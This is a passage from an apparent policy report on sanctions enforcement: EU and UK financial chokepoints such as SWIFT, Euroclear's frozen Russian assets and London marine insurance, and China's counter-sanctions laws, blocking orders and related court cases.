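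| Cases closed without deciding whether there was a breach | 36% in 2024-25 | Well below a third |
| Public actions that began with a self-report | 13 of 21 | Under half, with no fall in the number of self-reports |
| Penalties for deliberate evasion | Sabre, which reported itself | Several against firms that did not |

The thresholds are matters of judgement, but the one in the last row is the hardest to meet by relabelling cases or closing easy ones. The total value of fines would be a bad measure because one more fine the size of Standard Chartered's could multiply it.

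Even good results on all four would not show how many breaches go unnoticed. The Financial Conduct Authority is well placed to find out, at least for banks. In May 2026 it reported that weak screening and poor customer checks were among the most common causes of the breaches that firms disclosed. It could draw a random sample of old payments from the largest banks, screen them again with full data on who owned each company, and count those that should have been stopped. If it did this in 2027 and again in 2029, it could estimate how often Britain's banks break sanctions and whether breaches were becoming less frequent.

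## Which parts of world finance can the EU and the UK close off?

Catching offenders achieves little if the target can manage without the service a sanction withholds. The EU and the UK have no single chokepoint as large as dollar clearing, but foreign banks, shippers and governments rely heavily on several services based there.

| Service | Who can order a cut-off | What the target loses | What it can use instead |
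|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | EU | The standard way for its banks to send payment instructions abroad | A bank that is still connected, or another network |
| Euroclear | EU | The securities and cash it already holds there | Other depositories, but only for new savings |
| Euro payments | EU | Payments through banks in the EU | Dollars, renminbi or another currency |
| London currency trading, clearing and correspondent banking | UK | Dealings with banks and clearing houses in Britain | New York, Singapore, Hong Kong or Dubai |
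| London marine insurance | UK | Cover that ports around the world accept | Insurers elsewhere, or a state guarantee |

### The euro and the pound beside the dollar

Foreign banks normally make euro payments through correspondent banks that must comply with EU asset freezes. The EU can therefore block euro payments in the same way that OFAC can block dollar payments, but fewer payments depend on the euro than on the dollar. The rounded figures below are for 2025 and come from the International Monetary Fund, SWIFT and the Bank for International Settlements.

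| Share of | Dollar | Euro | Sterling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official currency reserves | 57% | 20% | 5% |
| Payments sent over SWIFT, by value | nearly 50% | nearly 25% | 7% |
| Cross-border bank lending | about 45% | about 30% | about 5% |

The euro's share overstates its usefulness for sanctions, because many of these payments and loans are between European neighbours. Traders outside Europe usually price oil and copper in dollars. When the Brazilian factory bought copper from Kestrel, or Adani bought gas from a trader in Dubai, there was no euro payment for the EU to block. Losing access to the euro hurts most when the target trades with Europe. A company that lost access only to sterling could usually keep trading.

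### Cutting banks off from SWIFT

SWIFT is a cooperative near Brussels that belongs to its member banks and connects more than 11,000 institutions. It carries payment instructions, while the money moves between accounts at correspondent banks. A disconnected bank keeps its foreign accounts but loses the normal, secure way of sending other banks instructions about them. It can use email, telex or a rival network, which is slower and more prone to error, or ask a connected bank to pay on its behalf.

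SWIFT is a Belgian company, so it must obey EU regulations. In March 2012 the EU banned it from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected about 30 of them. Iran's crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. It is unclear how much the disconnection contributed to this fall, because the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012 and banned EU insurers from covering the cargoes, while the United States threatened foreign banks that handled the payments.

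Events after the 2015 nuclear deal suggest that messaging wasn't the main obstacle. SWIFT reconnected most of the Iranian banks in early 2016, but the largest European banks still avoided Iran because they feared American penalties. In November 2018 SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again under pressure from Washington, though no new EU sanction required it. Washington can also influence Europe's depositories. In December 2025, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap*, an EU court upheld the Commission's permission for Clearstream, a German depository, to comply with American sanctions against an Iranian bank.

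The EU disconnected seven Russian banks from SWIFT in March 2022 and three more in June, including Sberbank. It left Gazprombank connected because European customers used it to pay for gas. Because some Russian banks kept access, researchers could compare them with those that lost it. Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch (2022), in *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data*, examined payments through the euro area's settlement system and found a sharp fall in transactions with sanctioned banks. This is good evidence that those banks lost euro business. It is weaker evidence about the effect of SWIFT alone, because several of them also faced other sanctions. It does not show that Russia traded less, because the banks' customers could move to another bank. Russia's current-account surplus passed $200 billion that year, a record, as energy prices soared.

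A partial cut-off therefore mostly shifts business from a country's disconnected banks to its other banks. Disconnecting every bank would do much more harm, but it would also stop European companies from paying for goods they still wanted to buy.

### Penalising foreign banks

Russian traders responded to these measures by paying through banks in other countries. Until 2024 the EU had few ways to reach those banks. In June of that year it gave itself the power to ban transactions with foreign banks and crypto platforms that handle payments for Russia's arms industry, and with foreign banks that use SPFS, the messaging network Russia built as a substitute for SWIFT. In July 2025 it made helping Russia evade sanctions more generally a ground for a ban, and listed two small Chinese banks. That October it banned transactions in A7A5, a cryptocurrency pegged to the rouble, and sanctioned its issuer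 in Kyrgyzstan.

The EU has long objected to American secondary sanctions, and says its own bans differ because they apply only to people and companies with a link to the EU. A bank in Central Asia breaks no EU law by handling a Russian payment. The EU cannot fine it, and its assets in Europe are not frozen. But once the Council has listed that bank, a bank in Frankfurt breaks the law by dealing with it.

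EU and American sanctions on foreign banks differ less in practice than in legal form. An American order that shuts a Dubai bank out of New York binds American banks, just as an EU listing binds European ones, and in both cases the foreign bank loses access because of a customer it served. The practical differences are that most foreign banks fear losing access to dollars more than to euros, and that all 27 EU governments must agree to each new listing.

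The EU can go further and restrict trade with a whole country. Since 2023 it has been able to ban exports of particular high-risk goods and related services to countries through which the goods reach Russia. The European Commission calls this a last resort, to be used after talks with the country concerned.

### London's banks and insurers

In April 2025, banks and dealers in Britain handled about 38% of the world's currency trading, roughly twice the American share. But Britain controls final settlement only in sterling. If a London dealer sells dollars for yen, the dollars move through accounts in the United States and the yen through accounts in Japan. Britain can, however, order any bank or clearing house on its soil to refuse a customer, whatever the currency.

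The most important of those clearing houses is LCH, which stands between the two sides of a trade and pays if one of them defaults. It handles most of the world's interest-rate swaps that go through clearing houses. A large bank shut out of LCH would find it harder and more expensive to protect itself against changes in interest rates, while an arms manufacturer might hardly notice. London's markets therefore give Britain more power over financial firms than over companies that only need to buy parts and get paid.

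Restricting correspondent banking can affect more kinds of target, since an exporter far from Britain may depend on a London bank to move its money. The payments that Citibank's London branch made for Russian clients show how large this business was before 2022. A customer who loses access to a London bank can look for a correspondent in Dubai or Hong Kong, although a bank there may also refuse if the United States has put the same customer on its sanctions list.

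Marine insurance gives Britain influence over ships that never visit a British port. Twelve mutual insurers, several of them run from London, cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage against oil spills, collisions and similar claims. Ports and canals commonly require proof of this cover. In December 2022 Britain, the EU and their allies used this dependence to impose a price cap on Russian crude. Their insurers and shipping firms could serve Russian crude exports only if the oil sold for $60 a barrel or less.

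Russia responded with a shadow fleet of tankers that use other insurers or carry cover of doubtful value. By October 2025 the EU had barred 557 ships from its ports and from buying its services. The Commission says the bans raise Russia's costs and reduce the number of ships that can carry its crude. That is plausible, but the size of the list is also evidence that many ships had found a way to operate without the usual insurers.

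### Russia's money at Euroclear

The largest test of a European chokepoint began in 2022, when the EU and its allies froze the reserves that Russia's central bank held abroad. Meduza's *Euroclear rejects Moscow ruling seeking massive damages keeps Russian assets frozen* (2026) puts the worldwide total at €260 billion, and other estimates go up to about €300 billion. About €210 billion is in the EU, according to Euronews' *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine* (2026), and most of that is at Euroclear in Brussels.

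Euroclear had more than €45 trillion of securities in custody in June 2026, according to its *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026). Those securities belong to its clients and stay off its balance sheet, but the cash they pay out goes on it. When one of the Russian central bank's bonds matures, the borrower pays Euroclear, but Euroclear can't pass the money to the central bank. The cash therefore accumulates, and Euroclear owes the central bank the same amount.

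By June, sanctioned Russian assets made up €202 billion of Euroclear Bank's €241 billion balance sheet, or 84%. They had reached €204 billion by the end of September, according to RIA Novosti's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026). Russia's central bank owns around €190 billion, and other sanctioned Russians presumably own the rest.

Euroclear reinvests the cash, and earned €5 billion in interest on the Russian assets in 2025. Since February 2024 an EU rule has required it to hand over the profits from reinvesting the central bank's cash, for the benefit of Ukraine. It had paid about €6.6 billion by mid-2026, with another €1.4 billion due in July. Belga's *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark* reports that Belgian tax on the Russian income came to €270 million in the first quarter of 2026, compared with €744 million for the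 EU.

The freeze cut Russia off from savings it had built up over many years, but it did not stop monthly income from oil and gas. The Council acknowledges that Russia's growth was robust after 2022, largely because of military spending, and weakened markedly only in 2025. A state that depended on its reserves to pay for imports would have suffered sooner.

### How the EU took away the veto

The freeze originally depended on the EU renewing its Russia sanctions every six months, so a single veto could have forced it to return the assets. Concern about this grew while governments were discussing a loan to Ukraine based on the assets (Mayer Brown, 2025).

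On 12 December 2025 the Council adopted a separate ban under Article 122 of the TFEU, which allows emergency economic measures by qualified majority. The Council did not need Parliament's approval either. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) forbids any direct or indirect transfer of the central bank's assets and has no expiry date. It is to end only when three conditions are met:

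- Russia has stopped its war against Ukraine;
- Russia has paid enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without economic harm to the EU;
- Russia's actions no longer pose a serious risk of severe difficulties to the EU economy.

Even then, the Council must vote on a Commission proposal to wind the ban down. Under the old system, the money would have been released if the Council had done nothing, but now a government that wants to return it must persuade most of the others.

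Lawyers disagree about whether Article 122 allows this. The Council argues that the war has already damaged Europe's economy, and that returning the money to Moscow would damage it further by funding more fighting and sabotage. It notes that member states spent more than €365 billion between 2022 and 2024 shielding households and firms from high energy prices. In its original proposal, the European Commission described the ban as a complement to the sanctions, with a different aim. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the measure is still mainly foreign policy, for which the treaties require unanimity. The first two conditions for ending the ban support this objection, because peace and reparations are ordinary aims of foreign policy. But the economic costs are also real, so the outcome may depend on how closely judges examine the Council's reasons.

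On 27 February 2026 the Russian central bank asked the EU's General Court to annul the regulation freezing its assets, in a case that Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026) lists as T-150/26. Interfax's *CBR challenges regulation blocking its assets in EU court* (2026) reports the bank's complaint that the regulation denies it judicial protection. The regulation forbids EU courts to enforce the bank's claims over the frozen money, but it preserves the bank's right to have a court review whether a refusal to pay was lawful. If the bank won, the freeze would probably need unanimous renewal again.

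The EU has used this majority-vote route only to prolong a freeze that every member government had already accepted. Imposing a new freeze this way would be a bolder step, and the Council would have to show that the target threatened Europe's economy, not just its security or values.

### The loan that Belgium stopped

Ukraine's supporters wanted to use the money itself as well as the interest. On 3 December 2025 the Commission proposed a "reparations loan". SAFE (2025), a finance research institute in Frankfurt, explains the plan:

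1. Euroclear would put the accumulated cash into a debt instrument issued by the EU.
2. The EU would lend the proceeds to Ukraine.
3. Ukraine would repay the loan only after Russia had paid reparations.

Supporters could say that this confiscated nothing, because Euroclear would still owe the central bank the full sum. But a court or a peace settlement could require Euroclear to pay while Ukraine still had the money. Euroclear owes sanctioned Russians about 22 times its core capital of about €9.2 billion, so somebody else would have to guarantee the difference.

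Belgium's government expected Russia to sue and possibly win large sums, and it doubted that the other member states would share the bill. At the summit of 18 December, Belgium persuaded them to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms frozen Russian assets still on the agenda* (2026).

Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, says in an interview summarised in Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026) that no amount of capital could withstand a one-sided confiscation or forced transfer of the Russian assets, and that international investors have begun to doubt the EU's respect for the rule of law. Her first point follows from Euroclear's balance sheet, but there is less evidence for the second. Euroclear's assets in custody rose from almost €44 trillion in March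 2026 to over €45 trillion in June, and the euro's share of official reserves has barely changed since 2021. However, rising share and bond prices can hide some withdrawals, and investors who have accepted a freeze might react differently to a loan that spends the cash.

In August 2026, Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland asked the EU to reconsider the idea, and the Commission resumed work on it. One proposal would move the assets from Euroclear to a new EU body, according to The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026). This might relieve Belgium of the legal risk, but the other governments would have to take it on. Belgium still demanded a watertight guarantee for Euroclear and the Belgian state.

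By November the EU had found a way to keep Russia's assets frozen by majority vote, but it had again set aside the idea of spending them, at least for its budget negotiations. Its ambassador in Kyiv, Katarína Mathernová, said that including the assets would make those talks impossible (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*). The Commission instead proposed another ordinary loan, worth €45 billion, but leaders failed to agree on it at a summit that ended on 27 November. Twenty-four governments were in favour, enough to approve the loan itself, but all 27 must approve the guarantee behind it. Slovakia, Hungary and the Czech Republic refused, and the leaders put the matter off until mid-December (Eyal, 2026, *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*).

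### Russia's answer in court

The central bank also sued Euroclear in Moscow. On 15 May 2026 a court there ordered Euroclear to pay 18.17 trillion roubles, around €200 billion, and in July another court rejected Euroclear's appeal. Euroclear does not recognise the Russian courts' jurisdiction, and EU law prevents anyone from enforcing the judgment inside the Union. The credit-rating agency Fitch considered the legal and liquidity risks from the frozen reserves remote over the following 12 to 18 months.

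The central bank can still try to collect in Russia or in a friendly country, as The Brussels Times' *Moscow court moves to recover €217 billion from Euroclear* points out. Euroclear holds assets for clients all over the world, so a ruling by a sympathetic court elsewhere could harm investors who had nothing to do with the sanctions. Even without such a loss, the sanctions and Russia's countermeasures cost Euroclear €146 million in direct expenses in the first half of 2026.

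On 23 July the EU changed its rules to let European courts forbid claimants from enforcing Russian judgments outside the Union, according to Kommersant's *Echos* (2026). Russia's central bank says Euroclear helped to shape that change. It has asked a Brussels court to send a bailiff and a computer expert to Euroclear's headquarters to secure any messages between the company and EU officials. It also wants a penalty of €500,000 for each day Euroclear fails to comply, up to €10 million. The court will hear arguments in February and March 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026).

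## What legal tools has China built to impose and resist sanctions?

China has prepared for sanctions, unlike Russia, which went to court after the EU had already frozen its money. Since 2020, China has written a series of laws to punish foreigners who impose sanctions on it and to stop companies from obeying those sanctions. Before that, it usually applied economic pressure without admitting it.

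The best-known example is Lotte, a South Korean conglomerate. In July 2016 South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system that China regarded as a threat, and Lotte later gave up a golf course for the site. Chinese inspectors began visiting Lotte's supermarkets. By the spring of 2017 the authorities had closed most of the chain's shops in China, generally citing fire safety, but Beijing never announced a sanction.

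A government can easily deny such pressure and quietly drop it. But a fire inspector can't order every bank in the country to freeze an account. A foreign company also can't easily change its behaviour if nobody will say what it did wrong, and closing shops does nothing for a Chinese company that has lost customers to foreign sanctions.

Chinese officials gave a different reason for moving to written law, the West's increasing use of sanctions against China. The drafters of the 2021 *Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* wrote that China needed legal support for its struggle with foreign powers and a fuller legal "toolbox". They also wanted to deter the people behind foreign sanctions by listing them individually. Global Times (2020) quoted a Chinese trade expert, Huo Jianguo, as saying that an earlier list gave China a "powerful legal basis" for acting against the United States. Officials can still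 use informal pressure such as fire inspections, because none of the new laws prevents it.

### The Unreliable Entity List

China announced its Unreliable Entity List on 31 May 2019, about two weeks after the United States restricted sales to the technology company Huawei. Companies then waited more than a year for the rules, which the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued on 19 September 2020 (Tang, 2020, *Navigating Chinese Unreliable Entity List*).

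A committee of central government departments, with its office at the ministry, decides whom to list. MOFCOM's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020) allow it to list a foreign company, organisation or person for either of two reasons:

- endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests;
- cutting off normal business with a Chinese company or person, or discriminating against one, in breach of normal market principles and with serious damage as a result.

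An ordinary business decision can therefore be enough. Chambers and Partners adds that the authorities do not consider whether the company acted deliberately or carelessly.

The committee can restrict or ban a listed company's trade with China and its investment there. It can also bar the company's staff from entering the country, cancel their work and residence permits, and impose a fine, for which the rules set no maximum. The rules don't mention asset freezes, but they allow "other necessary measures".

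During an investigation the company may defend itself, but the committee can skip the investigation if it considers the facts clear. It can also give the company a deadline to change its behaviour. If the company meets the deadline and undoes the harm, the committee must remove it from the list. Otherwise the company can only apply for removal, and the committee decides whether to grant it. The rules contain no right of appeal.

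### What happened to PVH

PVH is the American company that owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger. According to the law firm Zhong Lun's commentary *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, MOFCOM opened an investigation in September 2024 into whether PVH had discriminated against products from Xinjiang. American law presumes that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour and bars them unless the importer proves otherwise. A clothing company that sells in both countries therefore has a strong reason to avoid Xinjiang cotton, but doing so risks a place on the Chinese list.

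In February 2025 the ministry listed PVH, saying the company had violated normal market principles, interrupted normal transactions with Chinese companies and discriminated against them. Pinsent Masons' *China’s anti-foreign sanctions regime enters new era of enforcement* describes this as one of the first times China had listed a company outside the arms trade for its market conduct.

A listing doesn't ban anything by itself, because the committee decides on the penalty separately, and the February announcement did not specify one. A listed company may therefore keep trading, but a ban or a fine could follow at any time. PVH could try to get off the list by treating Xinjiang suppliers like any others, but American customs might then question its imports.

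### The blocking rules of January 2021

A blocking rule bars people under a country's jurisdiction from obeying certain foreign sanctions. On 9 January 2021, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued the *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures*, which draw on the EU's older blocking statute. The rules apply when a foreign law unjustifiably stops Chinese people or companies from doing normal business with a third country. They respond to secondary sanctions, such as American penalties on a Chinese refinery for buying Iranian oil. The rules would not cover an American ban on selling chips to a Chinese company, because no third country is involved.

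The procedure runs as follows:

1. A Chinese company that runs into such a restriction must report it to MOFCOM within 30 days. It can ask the ministry to keep the report confidential.
2. A committee led by MOFCOM considers whether the foreign measure breaks international law, and how it affects China's interests and Chinese companies.
3. If the committee finds the measure unjustified, MOFCOM can issue a prohibition order, which forbids people to accept, carry out or observe it.
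4. A Chinese company that can't follow the order may ask MOFCOM for an exemption.
5. If someone obeys the foreign measure anyway and harms a Chinese company, that company can sue for compensation. It can also sue anyone who profits from a foreign court judgment based on the blocked law.

MOFCOM can fine Chinese companies and individuals that fail to report or that ignore an order. Those that suffer heavy losses because they followed an order may receive "necessary support" from the government, though the rules don't specify an amount.

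The rules do not cover foreign measures provided for in treaties that China has joined. If China joined an AI agreement that expressly allowed its members to sanction violators abroad, MOFCOM could not use these rules to block the sanctions.

### The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law

The blocking rules only limit the damage from foreign sanctions, but the *Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* allows China to retaliate. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed it on 10 June 2021, about six weeks after first debating it.

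Chinese law uses the term "countermeasure" for a sanction that responds to a foreign measure China judges unlawful or hostile. Government departments can put a person or organisation on the Countermeasure List for taking part, directly or indirectly, in drafting, adopting or carrying out discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or organisations. In practice, the Foreign Ministry and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) make most of these decisions.

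The departments can then do any of the following:

- refuse the target a visa, keep it out of China or deport it;
- freeze or seize its property in China;
- forbid people and organisations in China to do business or cooperate with it;
- take other necessary measures.

An early draft would also have let the government confiscate property. Legislators removed that power because they thought confiscation called for more caution, so a target still owns the property China has frozen.

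The law lets the departments extend countermeasures beyond the listed person to their spouse and close relatives, to companies where they are a senior manager, and to any organisation they control or helped to set up or run. OFAC's 50 Percent Rule is narrower but automatic. If China listed Marr, his brother's shop could be at risk even if Marr owned none of it. But the freeze would extend to Kestrel Metals only if the ministry decided to include it, whereas under American law Marr's 60% stake would be enough.

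*China Enacts the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law*, a commentary on the legal blog Conflict of Laws, fairly objects that nobody can tell how far "indirect" involvement goes. A bank that freezes a Chinese official's account on OFAC's instructions has plainly helped to carry out a sanction, but the law doesn't make clear whether the lawyer who advised the bank, or the firm that sold it the screening software, has too.

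A target cannot appeal, because the law makes the departments' decisions final. In the EU, by contrast, Russia's central bank can ask the General Court to annul the rule that froze its money. The Chinese departments can lift a countermeasure if circumstances change, which may depend more on the target's government than on the target's own conduct. In April 2026, for example, China lifted its countermeasures on two Lithuanian banks after the EU dropped its sanctions on two Chinese financial institutions.

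Article 12 of the law works more like a blocking rule. It forbids any organisation or individual to carry out or help with foreign discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens and organisations, and it lets the victims sue. The article applies without a ministry first issuing an order.

### The implementing regulations of March 2025

In March 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *Provisions on Implementing the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2025), which set out how departments should apply the law. Each sanctions decision must name the target, the measures and the date they start. Police, customs, land registries, financial regulators and patent officials each freeze the property in their own field. This can include cash, bank deposits, shares, patents and money owed to the target.

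The regulations also give more weight to a reason for sanctions that the 2021 law put in a separate article near the end. Departments can list anyone who harms China's sovereignty, security or development interests, even if no foreign government has sanctioned anyone Chinese, so China can use the law to start a dispute as well as respond to one. Pinsent Masons found that most of China's listings in 2025 were connected with Taiwan.

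The State Council also added penalties. Government departments can summon people who carry out or assist foreign discriminatory measures and order them to correct their conduct. Departments can exclude people who fail to carry out a Chinese countermeasure from government contracts, restrict their trade, stop them from sending data abroad or limit their right to live in China. Foreigners who bring lawsuits abroad that damage China's interests can also face countermeasures, and nobody may enforce the resulting judgments in China.

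A target can ask the departments to suspend, change or cancel the countermeasures against it, for instance by showing that it has corrected its behaviour. According to *China's Counter-Sanctions Measures* (Li, 2026), a Chinese company that has to deal with a listed target can apply for permission. Chambers and Partners notes that there is no general licence for providing legal services to a target.

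### The April 2026 regulations and the Malicious Entity List

The newest tool is a set of State Council regulations on "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction", meaning a foreign state applying its own law to people or conduct with too little connection to that state. The regulations took effect on 7 April 2026, and state media published them six days later. In a commentary, the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (2026) linked them to an American threat to impose secondary sanctions on Chinese banks that handled Iranian money. It also argued that China's earlier tools dealt mostly with trade, while foreign pressure now came through data and court proceedings as well.

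The Justice Ministry decides, with other agencies, whether a foreign measure is improper. Under the text in Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026), it must consider whether the measure breaks international law, whether it harms China, and whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the country claiming jurisdiction. China also uses this last test, a nexus test, to support its own claims, and the regulations assert its right to act against conduct abroad that has an "appropriate nexus" to China. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) calls this the first express statement of that right. Neither the regulations nor the commentary on them sets a minimum strength for this connection.

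If the ministry finds a measure improper, it can announce this and order particular people or companies not to carry the measure out. Government departments can also put foreigners who promote or take part in such measures on the Malicious Entity List. The English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* calls this the "List of Unreliable Entities", but this list is separate from the 2020 one.

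The possible penalties are broader than under either older list. Departments can freeze a malicious entity's assets, fine it, ban its trade and investment, block its products and forbid people in China to give it data. The data ban might harm a foreign bank or carmaker more than an asset freeze would if it runs its Chinese business from abroad.

A listed company can apply to have the measures lifted if, for instance, it can show that it has corrected its behaviour. A Chinese company can sue if someone harms it by carrying out an improper measure. Squire Patton Boggs' *China's New Countermeasures Regulation* (2026) notes that officials have wide discretion and can hold listings in reserve. They seem to have done so up to now, since Li's August survey of China's sanctions gave running totals for the two older lists and mentioned no listing on the new one.

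| | Unreliable Entity List | Countermeasure List | Malicious Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by | Rules of September 2020 | Law of June 2021 | Regulations of April 2026 |
| Who decides | Committee with its office at MOFCOM | Government departments, mainly the Foreign Ministry and MOFCOM | Government departments, through a joint committee |
| Reason for listing | Harming China's interests, or cutting off or discriminating against Chinese companies | Helping to make or carry out sanctions on Chinese targets, or otherwise harming China's interests | Promoting or taking part in improper extraterritorial measures |
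| Asset freeze | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Trade, investment and entry bans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relatives and connected companies | No | Both, if the department so decides | Companies the target controls or helps to set up or run |
| How a target gets off | Meets a deadline, or applies | Applies, with evidence such as corrected behaviour, or department decides that circumstances have changed | Applies, with evidence such as corrected behaviour |
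| Appeal to a court | None in the rules | None, as decisions are final | None in the regulations |

Foreign companies are at a disadvantage because a Chinese company can sue them for obeying sanctions, but none of these texts lets them challenge the ministry in court.

### Sanctions powers in other laws

China can also punish foreign companies under laws that mainly serve other purposes. MOFCOM keeps an Export Control List of foreign organisations that may not receive Chinese dual-use goods. The ban also applies to foreigners, so a trader in Dubai may not pass Chinese-made components to a listed company. On 22 June 2026 China added ten American organisations to the list and barred its government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop wrongdoings of adding Chinese firms* (2026) reports that China took both steps in response to an American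 list of companies linked to the Chinese military.

Under separate regulations on supply chains, also from April 2026, the government can investigate a foreign company that stops supplying Chinese customers and then restrict its trade and investment. Zhong Lun warns that even moving a production line from China to South-East Asia might lead to an investigation. Since January 2026, a revised Cybersecurity Law has allowed the police ministry and other departments to freeze the assets of foreigners who seriously harm China's cybersecurity.

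China's Law on Foreign Relations requires the state to carry out sanctions adopted by the UN Security Council, which the government does by issuing notices. The notices contain no criminal penalties of their own, but according to Chambers and Partners, a bank that deals with a target of UN sanctions could face prosecution for money laundering. The Security Council could sanction a state that broke an AI agreement, though China could veto the sanctions.

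### The first blocking order

MOFCOM did not use its blocking rules for more than five years. Then, on 24 April 2026, the United States sanctioned Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian for allegedly buying Iranian oil. The United States had sanctioned four smaller Chinese refineries on similar grounds in 2025. L'Orient Today's *Chinese commerce ministry blocks US sanctions against five refineries* reports that those sanctions had caused the smaller refineries difficulties. On 28 April OFAC warned that foreign banks that helped with the refineries' transactions could face sanctions.

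MOFCOM responded on 2 May with a prohibition order that took effect immediately. It forbids people to recognise, enforce or comply with the American decisions to list the five companies, freeze their assets and ban transactions with them. The order does not cover other American sanctions on Iran, or other Chinese companies on OFAC's list.

Lawyers describe the order's reach differently. Li says that it binds entities in China. Zhao Deming, a lawyer at Global Law Office, reads it more broadly. In CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* (2026), he argues that MOFCOM based the order on the *Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* as well as the blocking rules, so a foreign company that refuses normal trade with the refineries could face a lawsuit and lose access to Chinese markets. Article 12 of the law supports his reading because it applies to "any" organisation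 or individual. The difference matters little in practice, though, for a company with no staff, property or customers in China.

Zhao also says that a company normally doesn't violate the order by ending a contract if the sanctions make the transaction impossible in practice. In his view, MOFCOM is targeting "over-obedience", where a bank, insurer or shipping company turns away business that it could still do.

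The order did not deter the US Treasury, which within ten days sanctioned 12 more companies and individuals over sales of Iranian oil to China and repeated its threat to act against foreign companies that support the trade (Bloomberg Law, *US Sanctions More Entities, Individuals Over Iran Oil Sales*, 2026). In June the United States temporarily lifted its sanctions on Iranian oil, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce bureau (2026). That may have eased the pressure on the refineries, but it would not necessarily have taken them off OFAC's list. Li's August survey mentions no fine or lawsuit under the order, so the order's effect on banks and traders is still hard to judge.

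### The Nuctech finding

China first used the April 2026 regulations against a European Commission investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, under an EU regulation on foreign subsidies. On 15 May the Justice Ministry announced that the Commission's cross-border investigative measures were improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, so nobody may carry them out or help with them. An employee in Beijing who sent the Commission the files it wanted without the ministry's consent could break Chinese law.

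This could also make sanctions harder to enforce. A European official who suspects a Chinese supplier of helping Russia would want similar records, such as contracts, emails and proof of who owns the company. The ministry has not said it would treat every foreign request for evidence this way, but the regulations would allow it to. The supply-chain regulations also penalise people who illegally collect information about supply chains in China, so a private investigator hired to find out who really bought a shipment of chips would have to be careful.

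### What a court case achieved

The leading case under the *Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* arose from a 2023 contract worth about $19.45 million, in which a Chinese marine engineering company agreed with a Swiss company to build equipment for a ship. After the United States sanctioned the Chinese company in June 2024, the Swiss company withheld the last $11.86 million.

On 18 September the Nanjing Maritime Court agreed to seize the ship, which was in China. The Chinese company sued under Article 12 on 11 October, claiming 86 million yuan. The Swiss company paid 99.7 million yuan into the court's account as security to free the ship. The judges explained to the Swiss company what Chinese law says about helping to enforce foreign sanctions, and the two sides settled on 19 November. Pinsent Masons reports that the Chinese company received everything it was owed.

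China's Supreme People's Court has since added the case to a database that guides judges in similar disputes. The case is well known, but its value as a precedent is limited because the parties settled, so no judge had to rule that the Swiss company had broken Article 12, or that a Chinese court could hear the claim even though the contract provided for arbitration.

The Swiss company also never defied the United States, since it applied to OFAC for a licence and got permission to pay the security. The lawsuit worked because the company had a valuable ship in a Chinese port and OFAC allowed the payment. A Chinese company whose foreign customer has nothing in China would have much less leverage.

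Chambers and Partners describes another case, from the Supreme People's Court's March 2026 report. A foreign company refused to sign a bill of lading, the document a buyer needs to collect a cargo, because the Chinese company involved was under sanctions. Unlike in the Nanjing case, the court ordered the foreign company to act: it had to hand over the document and pay compensation. But the order concerned a document rather than a payment through American banks.

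### Caught between two laws

A bank in Shanghai faces the most risk from a conflict between the two systems. Suppose it has Hengli as a customer and keeps a dollar account with a correspondent bank in New York. If Hengli asks it to pay a supplier in dollars, the New York bank would have to freeze the money. The Shanghai bank can refuse Hengli's request because, on Zhao's reading, declining a payment it can't make doesn't normally break Chinese rules.

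But if Hengli wants to pay a Chinese engineering firm in yuan, the Shanghai bank can make the payment without an American bank. If it does, the United States might cut off its dollar account. If it refuses because of the American sanctions, MOFCOM can fine it and Hengli can sue. For a bank with a large international business, losing access to dollars would probably cost far more than a fine and one customer's claim.

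The bank can ask MOFCOM for an exemption, explaining why it needs one and what the exemption should cover. MOFCOM must answer within 30 days of accepting the application, or sooner in an emergency. An exemption also protects the bank against a claim for compensation under the blocking rules. The April 2026 regulations have a similar procedure at the Justice Ministry for "special circumstances". Neither text explains what makes a good application, and Geopolitechs reports that businesses are waiting for guidance.

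Only Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exemption. A German manufacturer's subsidiary in Shanghai is a Chinese company, so it can apply, but its parent in Stuttgart cannot. If the parent orders all its subsidiaries to follow OFAC's list, the Shanghai managers must either disobey head office or get an exemption from Beijing.

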